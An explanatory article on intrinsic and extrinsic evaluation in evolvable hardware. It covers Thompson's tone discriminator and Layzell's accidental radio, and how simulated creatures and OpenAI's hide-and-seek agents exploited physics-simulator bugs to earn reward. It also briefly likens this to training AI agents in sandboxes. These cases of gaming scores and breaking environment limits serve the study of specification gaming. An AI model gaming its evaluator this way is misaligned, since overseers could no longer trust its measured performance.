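# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation: How Optimizers Exploit Real Hardware and Simulators

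## What are intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation?

Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation are two ways of testing the designs that an automatic search produces. Intrinsic evaluation runs and scores every design on real hardware, while extrinsic evaluation does this in a simulation, and engineers build only the best design. The terms come from early 1990s work on evolvable hardware, a field that uses programs imitating Darwinian evolution to design electronic circuits. Both methods can reward a design for something that will not help in actual use, but they tend to fail in different ways.

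Suppose a company wants a program to find good rules for when a heating thermostat should fire the boiler, and for how long. The program generates a set of rules, tests it for a night, scores it by how closely the room stayed at 20 degrees, and bases its next sets on those that scored well. This program is an *optimizer*, meaning any process that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. Evolutionary algorithms are optimizers, and so is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards its attempts receive. A *candidate* is one design, program or policy that the optimizer scores, here one set of heating rules. The *evaluator* is everything that produces the score: the test room, the thermometer, and the formula that turns a night of readings into a number. The *place of use* is the devices, surroundings and time in which the chosen rules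 must work, which for a thermostat means thousands of other houses over many winters.

The company cares how a design performs where it will be used, but only the evaluator's score guides the optimizer. More testing narrows the gap between the two but does not close it, because every evaluator tests only a sample of the possible conditions. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, give the example of a circuit with eighty input pins. Testing all 2^80 input patterns at a million per second would take longer than the universe has existed.

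### Evolutionary algorithms and rewritable chips

Most researchers in evolvable hardware chose the genetic algorithm as their optimizer, and Gordon and Bentley describe it step by step in *Evolving Hardware*. It starts with a population of random bit strings, each of which encodes one circuit. The evaluator feeds test signals to each circuit and scores the output. Selection then fills the next generation, for example by drawing two strings at random, copying the one with the higher score, and repeating until the population is full. Crossover cuts two strings at the same random point and swaps everything beyond the cut. Mutation flips each bit with a small fixed probability. Many versions also carry the best string over unchanged so that it isn't lost by chance. The cycle repeats until a circuit does the job or the generations run out. Most mutations do harm, but the rare improvements spread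 because strings with higher scores are copied more often. The algorithm needs only a score for each circuit, not an account of how the circuit works.

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit an engineer can change by writing to its memory. Thompson's *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* describes a typical FPGA as having hundreds of small blocks, a network of wires between them, and electronic switches that determine what each block computes and which wires it connects to. Memory cells on the chip hold the switch settings. A block with two binary inputs has four possible input combinations and must output 0 or 1 for each, so four bits of memory can specify any of the sixteen possible functions. Further bits set the wiring. Writing new bits turns the chip into a different physical circuit. This suits a genetic algorithm because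 the chip's configuration is already a string of bits, and flipping one changes a connection or a block's function.

### The digital abstraction

Engineers usually think of an FPGA as a set of logic gates, devices that take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A simplified model like this is an *abstraction*. The real gate is a group of transistors, and the voltages inside it vary continuously. The model works because the gate has high gain, meaning it amplifies very strongly. When the input voltage moves slightly past a threshold, the output goes almost all the way to the top or bottom of its range and stays there. Engineers call the top 1 and the bottom 0.

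The voltage takes on the order of nanoseconds to move from one extreme to the other, and during that time it is in between. Gates also differ in their delays. If an AND gate receives a signal and its inverse, its output should logically always be 0. In a physical circuit, the inverter takes a moment to respond when the signal rises, so both inputs are briefly high and the gate may output a short false pulse, called a glitch. Loops cause worse problems. If an inverter's output is connected directly to its own input, the logical description requires a value equal to its own opposite, which doesn't exist. The physical inverter oscillates or settles at an in-between voltage, depending on its gain and delays.

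Digital designers follow rules that hide such behaviour. In synchronous design, a clock sends a regular tick through the chip, and signals pass from one stage to the next only on the tick. The interval between ticks is long enough for every gate to settle. The basic rule for loops, as Thompson and Layzell (1999) state in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, is that a component's output may feed back to its own input only at particular discrete instants. Asynchronous digital design has no global clock and uses local signals between neighbouring parts instead. Manufacturers also set limits on temperature and supply voltage. Gordon and Bentley explain that within all these limits, the manufacturer can guarantee that the chip will act as the logical model predicts, and a design that works on one chip will work on the next. This property is called *portability*, and digital engineers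 give up most of what their transistors could do to get it.

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) makes the general point that a finished circuit must not depend on anything the designer's model leaves out, or the model stops being a guide to the circuit. The digital abstraction therefore constrains circuits as much as it describes them. Human designers accept the constraint because nobody can plan a large circuit transistor by transistor. A genetic algorithm that scores circuits on real chips does no planning, so it doesn't need the model. Unless someone builds the constraint into the search, the algorithm will try circuits with free-running loops and no clock as readily as any others.

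### De Garis's distinction

Hugo de Garis, who later led a "brain builder" group at ATR Labs in Kyoto, recalled in Times Higher Education that in the summer of 1992 he had the idea that a circuit might be able to evolve if it could be reprogrammed repeatedly. Until then, experimenters had little choice but to simulate candidate circuits, because making a chip for each one was impractical. De Garis called this practice extrinsic and noted that rewritable chips might soon let experimenters test candidates on real hardware, which he called intrinsic.

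Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, defines both approaches. In extrinsic evaluation, a computer simulates every individual until evolution is complete, and only the best one is then built in hardware. In intrinsic evaluation, every individual is physically implemented. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, which describes an evolved tone discriminator (a circuit that tells two audio tones apart), emphasizes that each score is a measurement of a physical circuit in a real chip. The genetic algorithm itself usually runs on an ordinary computer in both approaches, so the difference is whether the scores come from simulation or from physical hardware.

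An evaluation can be partly intrinsic and partly extrinsic. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands considered separately whether the device and its environment were real or simulated, since a real controller can drive a simulated robot through a simulated room. The evaluation is then intrinsic for the controller's electronics and extrinsic for the room. Mixtrinsic evaluation also combines the two, scoring candidates partly in simulation and partly on hardware within a single search.

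Gordon and Bentley doubt that the distinction is fundamental. They argue that a simulation built with enough time and care can represent any kind of circuit, so the range of circuits a search can reach depends on the level of abstraction and hardly at all on whether the test is real. This seems right in principle, since a simulator that modelled every transistor, stray capacitance and temperature gradient would offer an optimizer the same opportunities as the chip. But they also grant that such a simulation may not be worth the time, and in practice simulated tests tend to use high levels of abstraction and real tests low ones.

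### Why engineers chose one or the other

Either intrinsic or extrinsic evaluation can be faster. A detailed simulation of semiconductor physics runs far slower than the chip it imitates, and Layzell describes the computing power needed for even a partial model as a severe limit on extrinsic evolution. With robots, simulation is often faster, because a real robot moves in real time. If each controller needs a two-minute trial, testing fifty controllers in each of a hundred generations takes 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days without a pause. A crude simulation might take a few hours. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, treats this as the central worry about evolving physical robots, because a search that needs many trials may not produce results in a useful time. But Thompson, Harvey and Husbands found that the visual world of a camera-guided robot took so much computation to simulate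 adequately that testing in the real world was simpler and faster.

Extrinsic evaluation is also cheap to set up, since it requires only a computer and some software. Intrinsic evaluation requires a device that can change its circuit quickly and many thousands of times without failing, which early devices could not always do. Gordon and Bentley mention early work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, on a programmable chip that failed after about 10,000 rewrites. A population of one hundred would have worn it out in a hundred generations, so the researchers scored their circuits in a logic simulator instead.

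Some candidates can damage a real chip the first time they run on it, a risk that simulation avoids. Slides from 2002 by the electronics engineer Viraj Perera list ways to harm an FPGA by accident, including contention, in which two outputs drive the same wire towards opposite voltages, and more heat than the chip's package can shed. Careful engineers avoid such configurations, but a search that starts from random bits can produce them, so on a chip that permits them someone has to screen them out beforehand.

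Once the search is over, it is easier to work out what the winning circuit does if it evolved in simulation. The experimenter knows exactly which physical properties the simulator contains and can read the signal at any point in the circuit. Measuring equipment cannot access the signals inside an FPGA, and a circuit evolved on one may depend on physical properties that nobody anticipated. Layzell called the analysis of such circuits difficult or impossible.

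All of this assumes an adequate model, and Layzell's most serious objection to extrinsic evaluation concerns the commercial models available at the time. Circuit simulators such as SPICE are tools for conventional design. Their makers tuned them to transistors in conventional arrangements, and real devices behave quite differently from the simulation in other arrangements. A simulator can therefore be excellent for engineers but poor for a genetic algorithm, which may spend much of its time on circuits that no engineer would draw.

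### Two failures, and a scoring fault

*Hardware exploitation* means relying on a real physical effect that the designers' abstraction leaves out. *Simulator exploitation* means relying on simulated behaviour that does not occur in the real world. In both cases, the optimizer keeps a candidate that happens to depend on the effect because this raises its score, so "exploitation" does not imply intent or insight.

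Suppose the engineers' model of the heated test room includes the boiler, the air and the weather outside, but omits a hot pipe behind the wall that keeps warming the room for an hour after each firing. Rules that switch the boiler off early will score well in this room, and deservedly, because the pipe's heat is real. In a house where the pipe runs somewhere else, the same rules would leave people cold. Relying on the pipe's heat is hardware exploitation, and whether it does any harm depends on where the rules are used. Thompson largely regarded such effects as an opportunity, because evolution could use the glitches and cross-talk that designers work hard to suppress. He also recognized that no two silicon chips are quite the same, so a circuit that evolved on one might fail on another of the same model.

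Simulator exploitation has no such upside. Suppose the simulated boiler delivers full heat the instant it switches on. The winning rules may then fire it in one-second bursts. These hold the simulated room at exactly 20 degrees but would barely heat a real one, because a real boiler needs a minute to warm up. The difference between a candidate's performance in simulation and its performance in the real world is the *reality gap*. A simulator that is slightly wrong about everything will also produce a gap, even without exploitation.

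A *scoring fault*, by contrast, occurs when the scoring formula rewards something other than the intended task, whether the test is real or simulated. Suppose the formula averages the temperature over the night and compares the average with 20 degrees. Rules that hold the room at 10 degrees until two in the morning and at 30 degrees after that can earn full marks. They would do so in the real room, in a flawless simulation, and in every customer's house if the company measured success there by the same formula. The formula has to be changed, because neither better simulated physics nor a second test room would fix the fault.

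Developers of AI agents, models that act by running commands or sending messages, face de Garis's choice too. They can train an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment apart from real systems, where practice is fast and deleting a database does no harm. Or they can train it in real use, where its mistakes affect real customers and databases. The candidates are successive versions of the agent's learned behaviour. As with the real controller in the simulated room, one test can combine both kinds of evaluation. For example, an agent's code may run on a real operating system while a script plays the customer who asked for it.

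## What do optimizers exploit when designs are tested on real hardware?

The best-known case of hardware exploitation is the tone discriminator that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer with ordinary parts could do this easily by counting clock ticks between rises of the input, or by letting a capacitor charge through a resistor and checking how far it got. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each logic cell passes a signal along within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats only once a millisecond, so the circuit had to time intervals some 100,000 times longer than the delays of its own parts, which many people thought was impossible.

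Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure only a 10 × 10 corner of an early version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell connects to its four neighbours. Eighteen bits determine which function a cell computes and what it sends in each direction, so 1,800 bits describe the whole corner. No setting of those bits can damage the chip, because every internal connection runs one way and two outputs can never drive the same wire. The algorithm could therefore try any bit string without screening.

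The algorithm started from 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied crossover 70% of the time, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

### The score and the stages of the search

To score a string, a desktop computer reset the chip, wrote in the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, took one reading of the output per tone. The score was proportional to

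| k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones, whichever tone produced the higher voltage. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the search depended on that difference. With both set to 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the integrator gave a positive score to circuits that simply passed their input through to the output, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson fixed this scoring fault by measuring the effect and choosing constants that gave such circuits a score of zero. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, but that failed too, and he concluded that the score has to register very small improvements.

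None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input, with a ripple on top that was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1. By generation 650, the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone, and by 1,100 the behaviour for 1 kHz was almost perfect. The population then lost this partial solution, and at generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz. The waveforms were odd and grew odder, and Thompson writes that those of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

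By generation 2,800 the outputs had swapped, low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining defect was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of that generation as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

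The intermediate waveforms show that the cells were not working as logic gates, since the score did not require the circuit to follow the rules of digital design. The final output looks digital because a clean 5 volts or 0 volts earned the highest score, so it is little evidence of what the signals inside are like.

### Moving and heating the circuit

Thompson next tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Then he ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output at a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. Some clamps had effects too small for the program to detect but noticeable when added together, so Thompson settled those cases himself, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.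 The circuit needed only 32 cells. Oddly, some of them had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse.

Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A circuit that relies on such effects might work on only one patch of silicon. To check, he wrote the whole final population to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best member lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best member lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

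A population of closely related circuits therefore moved more easily than any single circuit. This helps an engineer who can rerun the search on every unit, but not one who wants to ship a single design. The move was also within a single chip. When Thompson and Layzell later put the circuit on a second chip of the same model, its performance got worse.

The circuit's behaviour changed gradually with temperature. At 31.2°C, roughly the temperature during the search, the output was a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for telling 10 kHz from 1 kHz. Both thresholds shifted when Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In the heat, the output for 10 kHz occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and in the cold, the output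 for 1 kHz briefly jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that the population had experienced during the search, and Thompson thought no more could reasonably be expected of it. Its only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature, and no test had rewarded a circuit for working outside that range.

### How did the circuit measure time?

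None of these tests explained the timing. In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, then drew the circuit as a logic diagram and divided it into parts A, B and C. Parts A and B contain free-running loops that pass through gates such as AND and OR, where one input can fix the output regardless of the others. A high input fixes the outputs of a chain of these gates, which breaks every loop, and within 20 nanoseconds everything in A and B is constant. Part C, a loop that holds its current value, drives the output pin. It was also static while the input was high.

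They then tested the circuit with single pulses. The output changed only when the input fell, and it reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds. That level depended only on how long the input had been high, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone. Yet according to both the diagram and the measurements, nothing was happening in the circuit while the input was high.

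The most obvious explanation was hidden activity, and the researchers looked for it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed at least one signal from every loop in the circuit to an external pin and saw no activity during the pulse. In case very short glitches were circulating unseen, they built a detector from two cells on the chip, but it detected none. They also ruled out beat frequencies between oscillations, heating of the silicon by its own current, and metastability, in which a component stays between 0 and 1 for a while.

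Attempts to copy the circuit failed. Thompson and Layzell simulated it in PSPICE, a commercial circuit simulator, and tried many values for the delays and for the stray capacitances that any real wiring has. The simulated circuit never separated the tones. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA makes its gates and matching the relative delays, but this also failed. Both copies had the right logic and roughly the right timing, so the original circuit probably depended on something in the FPGA's physical construction that neither copy included.

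Thompson and Layzell used the record of the search to find the first of the final design's ancestors to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit it descended from always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits behaved differently on the chip even though they have exactly the same logic diagram. The mutations between them had changed only details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell did not use.

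This partly explained the final circuit. Depending on its length, the pulse leaves part A in one of several slightly different starting states. When the input falls and the loops are free to run again, A oscillates differently for about 100 nanoseconds, and B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it, but they could not establish what preserves the length of the pulse while the circuit is static. They guessed that it was an unknown stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges.

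They could still assess whether the circuit would keep working over time. An optimizer that tests each candidate for five seconds might well select a circuit that fails after a month. But in this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input forces the whole array back to the same stable state, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into bad behaviour. Engineers can therefore give some assurance about its long-term behaviour, even though nobody understands its core mechanism.

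### The "disconnected" cells

Popular accounts usually focus instead on logic cells that seemed disconnected from the circuit but were needed for it to work. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) quotes a common version, in which five logic cells were "functionally disconnected". The story usually continues that disabling any one of them destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a widely read collection of anecdotes, says that Thompson disabled the elements outside the main circuit, assuming this would have no effect. It also says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

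Thompson's own account is less dramatic. He found the unconnected cells through the systematic clamping search, and clamping one of those in the top-left corner only added a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the function of one cell, however, severely degraded the circuit, even though no other part of the circuit used that function's output. This cell was not isolated, because two active signals also passed through it on their way to other parts of the circuit. The circuit tolerated a temperature range of 10 degrees.

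The 1999 analysis largely explained these cells, which were fine-tuning time delays. They all lie on or next to the paths carrying signals from part A to parts B and C, where the exact delays are crucial. When Thompson and Layzell varied those delays in simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the cells on the chip. This is still hardware exploitation, since a logic diagram cannot represent a gate that slows a signal in the wire beside it. But it is a minor part of how the circuit works, and the unexplained part is the timing.

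### Oscillators that depended on the laboratory

Thompson's circuit relied on effects inside one chip, but Paul Layzell's later experiments at Sussex showed that a circuit can rely on hardware well beyond that. Layzell built a test board, the "evolvable motherboard", because he could not choose the basic components of a commercial FPGA. A computer sets the board's grid of electronic switches, which connect plug-in components in any arrangement.

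Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an experiment in which he used ten transistors on this board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. The target was 25 kHz. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip, and Layzell wanted to do without them. A network of transistors hardly ever oscillates by chance, however. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on, so he also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise. The score was

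a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

where a is the strength of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples in 2 milliseconds, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness, and the last factor is greatest at exactly 25 kHz. If the frequency was 60 Hz or below, the circuit received only a. Layzell set this limit so that circuits could not earn points for the hum of the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in Britain.

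Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell say these were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency. They found it hard to work out how the circuits operated. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. They thought the board's switches almost certainly played an important part, since each is a semiconductor device with a little resistance, capacitance and inductance.

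Some circuits depended on equipment that nobody had considered part of the experiment. In earlier work, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. They had evolved with a current path to 0 volts through the oscilloscope's 10-megohm input. The circuits therefore relied on part of the evaluator, which a customer would not receive with them.

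Other oscillators relied on the order in which the evaluator set the board's switches. They stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. When the experimenters wrote the same configuration to the board again, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if they set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell infer that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. A tiny disturbance in the power supply could apparently disrupt that condition.

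### The evolved radio

A few circuits scored well without being oscillators. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. The circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 megohms kept the current low. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close, and fell again if the person was earthed.

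The radio exploited the hardware by using radio waves in the room and board tracks that act as aerials. Both are real physical effects that were missing from the experimenters' picture of ten transistors and some switches. The radio also depended on a scoring fault. Layzell wanted a circuit that generates a wave, but his formula measured only whether a wave was present at the output, with extra credit for strength. Amplifying a signal from another source satisfied the formula quite well for 2 milliseconds.

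Both faults contributed to the score. In a shielded room, the formula would still have rewarded amplified noise, but there would have been no outside signal steady enough to earn many points for frequency. If each test had lasted a full second, the radio waves would still have been there, but their fluctuating frequency would probably have scored badly. Layzell had foreseen the general problem, but he excluded only mains hum, the outside signal he knew about.

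*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts surprising machine-learning results into categories, which it describes as somewhat overlapping. One covers learners that game a training signal, and another covers learners that break the intended limits of their environment. The radio would fit both descriptions.

### The same effects on modern chips

Thompson's work was difficult to repeat for about twenty years because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series, whose documentation explained what every configuration bit did, and manufacturers of later chips kept that information secret. Reverse engineers eventually worked out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock again.

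They first measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They designed an oscillator by hand, a chain of all 96 cells they were using, and ran the same configuration on four chips in the same room. It oscillated at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. No search had tuned this circuit to any of the chips, so the spread reflects differences in how the chips were made. The spread would not matter in a clocked design, provided the clock allowed enough time for the slowest chip.

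Whitley and colleagues then evolved a pulse oscillator on one chip over 100 generations and tried the best circuit on three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a very different frequency from the one it evolved to produce. They also heated the original chip to 62°C, and the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had nearly warmed back up.

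The differences between chips shifted the hand-made oscillator by a few percent but stopped the evolved one on two chips out of three. Both circuits ran without a clock, so the lack of a clock cannot be the whole explanation. The search had presumably found a configuration that worked only within a narrow range of its own chip's physical properties. This is one circuit on a handful of chips, and its performance fell much more than the 7% that Thompson's circuit lost when he moved it within a chip. The loss from moving an evolved circuit seems to vary a lot from case to case.

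The new oscillator was also imperfect in the setup where it evolved. The evaluator counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score depended only on how close this count came to the target, so it did not reward even spacing. The winning circuit produced roughly the right number of pulses but spaced them irregularly, and its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a test period too short to enforce a regular rhythm.

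*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40 chip, using a method that can reconfigure the chip over 130 times faster than earlier attempts. The result was therefore not unique to the early Xilinx chip that Thompson used. The new circuit may still keep time differently from the original, since two searches can reach the same behaviour through different physical effects.

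### The case for leaving the physics in

Thompson saw all this as a reason to use real hardware. Engineers restrict how the parts of a circuit affect each other because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and doped silicon in it. An optimizer that only measures results doesn't need those restrictions. Thompson thought he could reasonably claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

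Thompson and Layzell later argued that conventional designs, which are planned from the top down, may be hard to improve through small random changes. Some unconventional circuits may improve more easily, so restricting the search to conventional designs could make it less likely to succeed. The tone discriminator supports this to some extent, since its first useful ancestor differed from its predecessor in a way that a purely logical model would not have represented.

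More recent work uses the physics of the chip on purpose. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved networks of FPGA cells that run without a clock. In under 250 generations, one network of 100 cells evolved to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three steps and 100% accuracy. It had no memory cells for the data, so the bits persisted only in the chip's natural capacitance and signal delays. Another network classified more than three million handwritten digits a second, and evolution raised its accuracy from about 31% to almost 60%. A conventional neural network could reach about 87% on the same heavily reduced images, so the evolved network's advantages were speed and low power, not accuracy. *Evolution in Materio* credits Thompson with first pointing out that evolution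 was exploiting the physics of the gates, and describes how Harding and Miller later extended the idea beyond silicon by using liquid crystal to filter signals.

Relying on one chip's quirks is harmless if every chip gets its own solution. Whitley and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm that adjusted the timing of finished chips whose several clocks had drifted out of step because of manufacturing differences. Relying on quirks becomes a problem when one solution has to work on a million chips. Thompson called this the outstanding problem with leaving evolution unconstrained. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, and later tried this on a smaller scale.

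Bird and Layzell also claim that testing on real hardware can produce things that simulation in practice cannot. Their example is a new sensor, one that responds to something the device did not use before. The radio is such a sensor, since nobody gave the circuits an aerial or listed radio waves among their inputs. The only earlier case they know of is a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate, in which iron threads grew and dissolved, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day the threads formed an "ear" that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

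The programmer of a simulation has to specify how each stimulus affects each component, and includes only the stimuli that seem relevant, to keep the simulation manageable. A simulated circuit can use those stimuli in unexpected ways, but it cannot respond to any that were left out. If Layzell had simulated his transistors, he probably would not have included the radio emissions of the computers in the room, so no candidate circuit could have become a radio.

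This conflicts with Gordon and Bentley's view that a sufficiently careful simulation can represent any circuit, but less than it first seems to, because Bird and Layzell mean that it is impossible in practice. A simulator could produce a radio if someone had thought to include radio waves. Once Bird and Layzell knew that their oscilloscope was providing a path to 0 volts, they added a resistor to a simulation to represent it, and the simulated circuit worked. Thompson and Layzell could not do the same for the tone discriminator because they never found out what to add.

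## What do optimizers exploit when designs are tested in simulation?

In simulation, optimizers exploit the simulator's errors rather than unexpected physical effects, such as a circuit turning into a radio. Simulators compute motion, contact and force by approximate rules, which sometimes give a design a better result than it would get in the real world.

Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, ran into several of these errors in the early 1990s while evolving virtual creatures. Each creature had a body of jointed rigid blocks and a network of simple computing elements that read its sensors and set the forces at its joints. A genetic algorithm changed bodies and networks together, usually in populations of 300, of which the best fifth survived each generation. The evaluator scored each creature by simulating it for about ten seconds in water or on land and measuring, for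 example, how fast it swam. After 50 to 100 generations, many creatures paddled with flippers or wriggled like water snakes. But before Sims corrected his simulator, some moved in ways that real physics does not allow.

### Time steps that are too long

A computer cannot follow motion continuously. It calculates the forces at one instant, moves everything a short step forward in time, and calculates the forces again. Sims's simulator at first used the simplest rule for this, the Euler method:

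new position = old position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step. The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, although they change continuously. The error is small for slow motion, but it can add a lot of energy when motion is fast.

For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. At 100 steps a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% of its energy per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains about 39%.

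Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but they also gained energy from fast movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that some of them twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures were scored on swimming speed, so these had the most offspring. The simulator Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method, which estimates the error of each step and shortens the step when the error is too large.

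Nick Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots, simulated bodies made of many small flexible cells. To save computing time, their program set the length of the time step by the number of cells, using shorter steps for bodies with more cells because it treated them as less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which the program simulated in long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for contact. The program then pushed them back out with an upward force, which gave the robot energy it had not generated. The robots vibrated and drifted rapidly across the ground.

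In this case, the size of the simulation error depended on the candidate's design. A time step that would have been harmless for a large robot became a source of energy once the search had shrunk the body. Cheney's team changed how the simulator calculated the time step, set a minimum body size and added damping where the robot touched the ground.

### Faulty rules for contact and force

Unlike real solid objects, simulated ones can pass through each other until the program detects the overlap and corrects it, and the correction may be wrong. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. One of Sims's measures for jumping was the greatest height reached by the lowest part of the body, so these creatures scored as excellent jumpers.

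Baker and colleagues at OpenAI later built a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. They trained two teams by reinforcement learning, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The seekers learned to climb over walls using ramps. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the game. The seekers could not climb in without the ramp, so the hiders collected more reward.

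The seekers could move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, because the simulator applied force directly to each agent's body. They moved a box next to a ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A real person could not do this, because pushing themselves forward with their feet would push the box backward. The simulated force did not push back on the box, so the agent and the box could travel together. From the moving box, the seekers could get past walls meant to keep them out and earn their reward by finding the hiders.

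Sims had included a similar limit, though it did not protect him from errors elsewhere in the program. Each joint's maximum force was proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, so a creature could not have limbs that were thin but very strong.

### Numbers and formulas outside their range

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets how hard the drums brake. A good controller stops the plane without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to be difficult, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

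He could find nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The program stored forces as numbers with a maximum size, and anything larger rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer passing its highest reading. The winning controllers produced forces so large that the program sometimes recorded them as zero. Zero force meant zero stress, which earned a perfect score, although a real aircraft would have been subjected to the full force.

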